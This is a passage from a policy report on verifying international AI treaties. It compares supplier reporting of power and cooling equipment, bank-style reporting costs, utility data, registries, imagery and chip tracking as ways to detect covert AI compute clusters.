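These checks also work only if the records come from someone the state cannot instruct. A state that makes its own equipment could alter the factory's records to match its declaration. Inspectors could still find a discrepancy by counting machines at the site, but the records would not reveal it.

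### How much doubt a treaty can bear

No set of sources could prove that a state has no covert cluster, so other parties have to decide how much doubt they can accept. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses the certainty a verifier needs as one of the political choices in designing a treaty. Baker and colleagues give 90% confidence as an example of a standard a verifier might consider sufficient.

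How much a covert project matters depends partly on what the treaty allows. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert project of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have only 0.05% of the world's computing capacity, so it might give its owner little advantage. If a stricter treaty shut down most large clusters, the same project could be among the most powerful left. It would have 6,250 times the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues propose as the limit for unmonitored sites.

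The evidence a treaty needs also depends on its purpose. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs but does not cap AI capabilities. Such an agreement would reduce the risk of surprise, and its parties might accept more doubt than they would under a ban. But evidence of a run would come too late if it appeared only after the model existed. An equipment order could give earlier warning if the supplier would report it.

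Daley also warns that better technology doesn't end the political argument over doubt. During the test-ban talks, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise cite the cluster under a dam as a reason to demand more access.

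More access can make a state less willing to cooperate. A full list of transformer deliveries could show an adversary which military bases were expanding and how quickly a country could build new computing capacity. Daley recommends designing monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets. For supplier records, a joint office might compare deliveries with declared sites and pass on only the discrepancies, though the office itself would still have to see the sensitive records.

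### Where supplier reporting would be decisive

A simple calculation can show when supplier reports would meet the 90% standard. If *p* is the initial chance that a state has a covert cluster and *D* is the chance that the available sources would find it, then a search that finds nothing gives this level of confidence that the state is complying:

*confidence = (1 − p) ÷ [1 − p + p × (1 − D)]*

Suppose the initial chance of cheating is 30%. The detection rates in the table below are rough guesses for a cluster of at least 100 MW that its owner is trying to hide. The existing sources include satellites, inspections and intelligence, but exclude records that the suspected state could falsify.

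| State | Existing sources find | Missed clusters that suppliers reveal | Confidence without suppliers | Confidence with suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own equipment | 60% | 2% | 85% | 86% |
| Imports from friendly makers | 60% | 10% | 85% | 87% |
| Imports from independent makers | 60% | 41% | 85% | 91% |
| Hosts foreign-built sites | 80% | 50% | 92% | 96% |

Supplier reports are decisive only for the state that imports its equipment from independent makers. They add confidence about the state that hosts foreign-built sites, but the other sources already meet the standard there. They barely change the result for the state that makes its own equipment, so they would do little to show whether there is a covert project in China.

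The favorable result holds only if the importing state has no friendly seller and did not buy enough equipment before the records begin. It is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If each of the four conditions for a useful report has a 75% chance instead of 80%, confidence falls to just under 90%. A 10 MW cluster would be even harder to find, because orders for its six small transformers and ten chillers would look like ordinary ones, and a treaty would probably not allow enough inspections to check every such order.

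If the initial suspicion of cheating is 20%, the existing sources in the importing state would already give 91% confidence, so supplier reports would not change the decision. If it is 50%, all the sources together would have to find 89% of covert clusters, which means suppliers would need to reveal about 72% of those that existing sources miss. Supplier reports could change the decision when the parties already trust each other somewhat, but probably not when each expects the other to cheat.

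## What supplier reporting costs and what else the effort could buy

Supplier reports would help most in finding clusters in converted factories and in states that import equipment from independent makers. Whether the reports are worth having depends on their cost, which researchers have barely studied. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only the technical feasibility of detection methods, and warn that legal and commercial barriers may block a method before its technical limits matter.

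### Legal, diplomatic and commercial costs

A US reporting duty would probably need a new law, and companies could challenge it in court. The Treasury Department faced lawsuits when it required companies to report who owns them, and in March 2025 it exempted about 99% of the entities it had covered, according to GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress. Six law enforcement agencies had early access to the ownership database, but their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026. If supplier reporting failed in a similar way, the government would bear most of the cost, though equipment makers would also have paid for reporting systems they no longer needed.

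Buyers would bear most of the cost of a leak. A list of equipment orders could show competitors where a cloud company plans to expand years before it announces anything. An authority could reduce the risk by letting few people see the list, but then fewer investigators could use it. By comparison, 464 agencies can search the reports that US banks file about their customers, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). (FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the part of the Treasury that collects those reports.)

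Makers, lessors and resellers would be liable for reports they failed to file. In fiscal year 2025 FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in three cases, including one against TD Bank. Fines of that size would encourage makers to report every doubtful order, which would produce more useless reports. Customers might also sue a maker for revealing confidential contract terms, so the law would have to protect makers that report in good faith.

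The diplomatic difficulties arise mainly from deliveries outside the United States. A US law could cover foreign equipment delivered in the United States by making importers report it. But of the three main makers of large gas turbines, one is German and one is Japanese, and Daikin, a major chiller maker, is also Japanese. To learn about their sales in other countries, the United States would need Germany and Japan to pass similar laws or let their companies report to an American authority. Both would probably ask for American makers' records in return. The burden of these negotiations would fall on governments, and exporters could face one country's demand for records that another country's confidentiality rules forbid them to share.

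Financial investigators avoid some of this conflict by exchanging information case by case. FinCEN belongs to a network of 182 national agencies that collect reports in their own countries and answer one another's questions. In fiscal year 2025 it received 1,131 requests from foreign agencies and answered 1,115. Governments could share equipment reports the same way, although they may be less willing to share information about their own AI construction than about money launderers.

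Equipment makers would pay for the staff and software, then pass on what they could in higher prices. Under a broad reporting duty, hospitals and factories would pay some of these costs too.

Delays could cost far more than paperwork. At a typical $30 billion per gigawatt, a 100 MW data center costs about $3 billion. If the owner had already spent that money at an annual financing cost of 8%, each week of delay would cost:

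*$3 billion × 0.08 ÷ 52 ≈ $4.6 million*

Data center operators would bear this cost, along with any lost revenue. The law could avoid it by requiring makers only to notify the authority of an order, without waiting for approval.

Makers covered by the law would also lose sales if buyers switched to makers it doesn't cover. That risk is probably small for large turbines and transformers while buyers face waits of two years or more, because few makers have spare capacity. It would grow as shortages eased, and it is already larger for small generators and chillers, which more companies make. Switching would also weaken detection, because the buyers who most want to hide a cluster would have the strongest reason to switch.

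### What banks' reports cost and how often anyone uses them

Bank reporting is the closest comparison to supplier reporting among large programs with published figures. US financial institutions must file a suspicious activity report when a transaction may involve a crime. They must also file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. In fiscal year 2025 they filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports.

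Estimates of the cost differ more than tenfold. The lower, official one appears in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024). The higher one comes from a survey of 15 banks by the Bank Policy Institute (2024), a trade group that lobbies for lighter rules. The table uses the official wage of $37.79 an hour for both.

| | Official estimate | Bank survey |
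|---|---|---|
| Hours per suspicious activity report | 1.98 | 21.41 |
| Cost per report | $75 | $809 |
| Cost of 4.37 million reports, the number filed in 2022 | $327 million | $3.5 billion |

The official estimate leaves out much of the work that comes before a report, such as reviewing automatic alerts and deciding which ones to investigate. The survey's figure is probably closer to the full cost for the 15 banks that answered, but they may not be typical of the more than 11,000 filers.

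Authorities never look at most of these reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023. A Bank Policy Institute study found that about 4% of some 640,000 suspicious activity reports filed in 2017 led to any follow-up. At that rate, banks spent about $1,900 to $20,000 for each report that investigators followed up.

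Bank reports seem to help investigators more with known suspects than with finding new ones, as purchase records did in the nuclear cases. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6% of the criminal cases that the US tax agency opened had a main subject who appeared in at least one bank report, but only 11.7% of its investigations began with a report. Even the 11.7% may overstate what the reports added, since investigators might have found some of those suspects another way.

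Reports that require judgment lead to more investigations than automatic ones. Among the tax investigations that began with a bank report, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report, even though banks filed more than four times as many cash reports. A suspicious activity report was therefore roughly 40 times as likely as a cash report to start an investigation.

A duty to report every order above a certain size would resemble the cash reports. Lawmakers could add a duty to flag suspicious orders, such as those from buyers who refuse to name the end user. But the nuclear cases suggest that suppliers often can't tell when an order is suspicious.

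The comparison with banks has several other weaknesses:

- About 335,000 institutions and other businesses file financial reports, while far fewer companies make heavy electrical and cooling equipment. The total cost of supplier reporting should be much lower.
- Equipment makers might pay more per report at first, because they would have to learn who will use each order. At 11 banks that GAO studied, verifying customers' identities took 29% of compliance spending, slightly more than the 28% for reporting.
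- Financial crime is common, but a country may have no covert AI cluster at all. Even a well-designed program could run for years without finding one.
- Nobody has good data on how much bank reports help. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) notes that law enforcement agencies usually don't track it.

The cash reports also show why lawmakers should revise thresholds regularly. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation. GAO found that this adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014. A fixed threshold in megawatts would have the opposite problem and catch too few clusters as chips improve. FinCEN (2026) proposed letting financial institutions focus their compliance work on higher-risk areas.

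### A break-even test for three designs

A reporting program is worth its cost only if

*n × G × V > C*

where *n* is the number of covert clusters expected per year, *G* is the added chance of detecting each one, *V* is the value of finding it, and *C* is the yearly cost. The program must also do more good than the best alternative use of the same money and staff. If it deters someone from building a cluster, that counts as a success too, although the authority may never know.

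Three designs illustrate the trade-off. A broad duty would require makers to report all large orders, including those for chillers, and the total ordered for each address. A narrow duty would cover only large turbines and transformers. The third design would have makers record buyers and delivery sites but hand over the records only on request.

The example below uses $800 per report, close to the bank survey's figure. The other costs and the number of reports are invented. The example assumes one covert cluster every ten years, hidden in a converted factory, and a 50% chance that existing sources would find it.

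| | Broad duty | Narrow duty | Records on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports or answers per year | 50,000 | 2,500 | 250 |
| Cost to makers | $40 million | $2 million | $1 million, mostly for storage |
| Cost to the authority | $10 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Added chance of detection | 25 points | 1 point | None |
| Value per cluster needed to break even | $2 billion | $4 billion | Cannot break even on discovery alone |

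The narrow duty costs less than a tenth as much as the broad one but is worse value against this evader. A converted factory may need no large turbine or transformer, so the authority would pay for reports on sites it could mostly find anyway. The broad duty is still better value if each report costs only $75, although it would then break even at about $550 million.

Whether finding a cluster is worth $2 billion depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. Spending that much would be hard to justify if the rule only caught a company that failed to file a form, but it might be a low price if the cluster could train a system capable of causing a catastrophe. The $2 billion estimate depends heavily on how often anyone hides a cluster. If it happened every year instead of every ten years, the broad duty would break even at $200 million per cluster found.

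The narrow duty does much better against a treaty party that imports its equipment. A covert cluster of at least 100 MW would normally need large transformers or turbines. Under the favorable assumptions used earlier, foreign makers' reports would raise detection from 60% to about 76%. If the narrow duty captured all of that gain, it would break even at:

*$4 million ÷ (0.1 × 0.16) = $250 million*

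This leaves out diplomatic harm, which could be the biggest drawback. It also assumes that the state can't find a friendly seller. But it suggests that one law may not suit both a domestic regulator, which mainly needs chiller reports, and treaty parties, which mainly need records of large imports.

Records that equipment makers keep for inspection are useful only for checking declarations and identifying the owners of known sites. US investigators with credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism can already ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a suspect. In fiscal year 2025, investigators made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. An AI authority could ask equipment makers about a suspicious address or buyer in the same way. Makers would disclose far fewer trade secrets than if they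 had to report every order.

### Four other uses of the same effort

The broad duty in the example would cost $50 million a year. An authority could spend that money on utility reporting, a registry, satellite images or chip tracking instead.

Wider utility reporting would require every utility to list customers that draw several megawatts around the clock, and any customer whose load suddenly becomes steady. Many factories use less power at night, so this reporting would catch some factories converted to AI clusters without any information about their equipment. Utilities that already collect hourly readings would need little new hardware. The reporting would still miss off-grid sites and any AI cluster that replaced another steady load.

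In a data center registry, operators would list their sites, owners and computing capacity. An operator hiding a cluster would leave it out, so the registry alone would find almost no hidden clusters. Its main benefit would be to help investigators rule out lawful sites. In the earlier screening example, halving false alarms nearly doubled the share of true leads. A registry could do the same for supplier reports, so it would be more useful alongside them than in place of them. Companies may be slow to register, however, as Texas found when only 28 responded to its survey.

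More satellite imagery would be most useful abroad. At $15 per square kilometer, $50 million would buy about 3.3 million square kilometers of commercial images, enough to cover Texas almost five times. Covering China once would cost nearly three times that sum. Images would still do little to show whether a factory that already had large cooling units on its roof housed an AI cluster.

| Alternative | Against a cluster in a converted factory | Against a treaty party that makes its own equipment | Who does the work |
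|---|---|---|---|
| Wider utility reporting | Good if the load pattern changes | Poor, because the state controls the records | Utilities |
| Data center registry | Indirect, by explaining lawful sites | Poor without inspections | Operators |
| More imagery | Poor if the equipment looks normal | Fairly good for large new sites | The authority |
| Chip tracking | Good if it covers the chips from the start | Good only with access to the state's chip factories | Chipmakers, owners and inspectors |

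Utility reporting is the natural first step for a domestic authority because it uses records that already exist and could reveal some of the same converted factories as a broad reporting requirement for suppliers.

### The case for tracking chips instead of data centers

Chip tracking means recording each AI chip when it leaves the factory and later checking where it is. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure nobody removes them. Alternatively, servers around the world could verify a chip's rough location by timing its replies to their signals, since replies from farther away take longer to arrive. Physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access. Remote checks would need more secure chips, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

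In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart give three arguments for tracking chips rather than looking for data centers.

Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide sites of 5,000 H100s each, along with their cooling equipment. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Sites of this size matter because developers can increasingly train one AI model across several sites, so a state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 of them.

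The possibility of splitting a cluster across several sites is also a strong argument against supplier reporting. With a 20% overhead for cooling and other uses, each site would need about 7.6 MVA of transformers, so an evader could stay under a cumulative limit of 10 MVA per address. A limit low enough to catch these sites would also produce many more reports about ordinary buildings. Chip tracking avoids this problem because inspectors look for the chips, however many buildings house them.

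They also argue that an AI agreement regulates chips, not buildings. In 2024 more than 80% of data center power went to computing other than AI, so inspectors who checked every large data center would waste most of their visits. Some of those buildings would also hold classified government networks. AI's share has grown since then, which weakens the point about wasted visits, but transformers and chillers are even less specific to AI than data centers are.

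The third argument is that inspectors could monitor the few companies in the chip supply chain far more easily than the many makers of transformers and chillers. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

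However, the third argument is weaker for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. If Chinese factories make Huawei's chips, the state could falsify their production records just as it could falsify transformer sales. Inspectors would need access to those factories, but there are few enough that this would be more practical than inspecting every equipment maker.

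Scher and Thiergart say an international agreement should monitor both chips and data centers, with more emphasis on chips, but that focusing on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation.

### Chips with no known owner and smuggled chips

Two figures from Epoch AI seem to count against chip tracking. It attributes 3.36 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners, and its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025.

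The first figure mostly reflects the limits of public information. Epoch AI estimates that roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing capacity belongs to owners it doesn't list separately. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of that. Other owners include national AI projects, which provided about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and companies such as Tesla. Epoch AI also mentions government laboratories. Chip sellers probably know many of these buyers, so a government that could demand their sales records would start out knowing who owns much more of this capacity.

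Chips with known owners may leave a larger gap, because Epoch AI's ownership data don't include their locations. A company that owns 100,000 chips could declare 90,000 and put the rest in a converted factory. An equipment order could reveal the factory's address, but a rule requiring owners to register each chip's location would do so more directly.

The smuggling estimate is stronger evidence of a problem. Its median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI thinks journalists and authorities have probably detected only about a quarter of the chips that smugglers diverted, with a range of 10% to 80%. It bases that rate partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

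Smugglers have evaded export controls, but those controls did not include continuous chip tracking. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found restricted chips reaching China through university contracts and through shipments via Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also examined the opaque ownership of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. To close these routes, it recommends checking who uses the chips after the sale.

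A single check may not be enough to rule out diversion. One broker said that a $120 million order had triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, yet Epoch AI includes that broker's 2,400 chips in its list of alleged diversions. Supplier reports have the same weakness, since a buyer can move the equipment later.

Counting chips can work better. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it took inventory at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China, but investigators knew from the count how many to look for. Running them all would take about 100 MW, based on Epoch AI's estimates of power use per chip. Transformer and chiller reports might help find them if they were all in one place.

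Supplier reports might miss chips bought on the Chinese black market. One seller told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. An order of 300 H100s would draw less than half a megawatt, far too little to need heavy equipment, and 2,000 would draw about 3 MW. A buyer could combine many such orders, but the cluster would be in China, where other governments can't require equipment makers to report.

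Smuggling is therefore a stronger reason to improve chip tracking than to require supplier reports. If chip tracking found 70% of the converted-factory clusters that existing sources missed, a broad supplier duty would raise the chance of detection by 7.5 percentage points instead of 25. Each cluster found would then have to be worth about $6.7 billion, instead of $2 billion, for the duty to break even. Supplier reports would keep more of their value before chip tracking was running, and against anyone who already had enough untracked chips for a large cluster but still had to buy power and cooling equipment.
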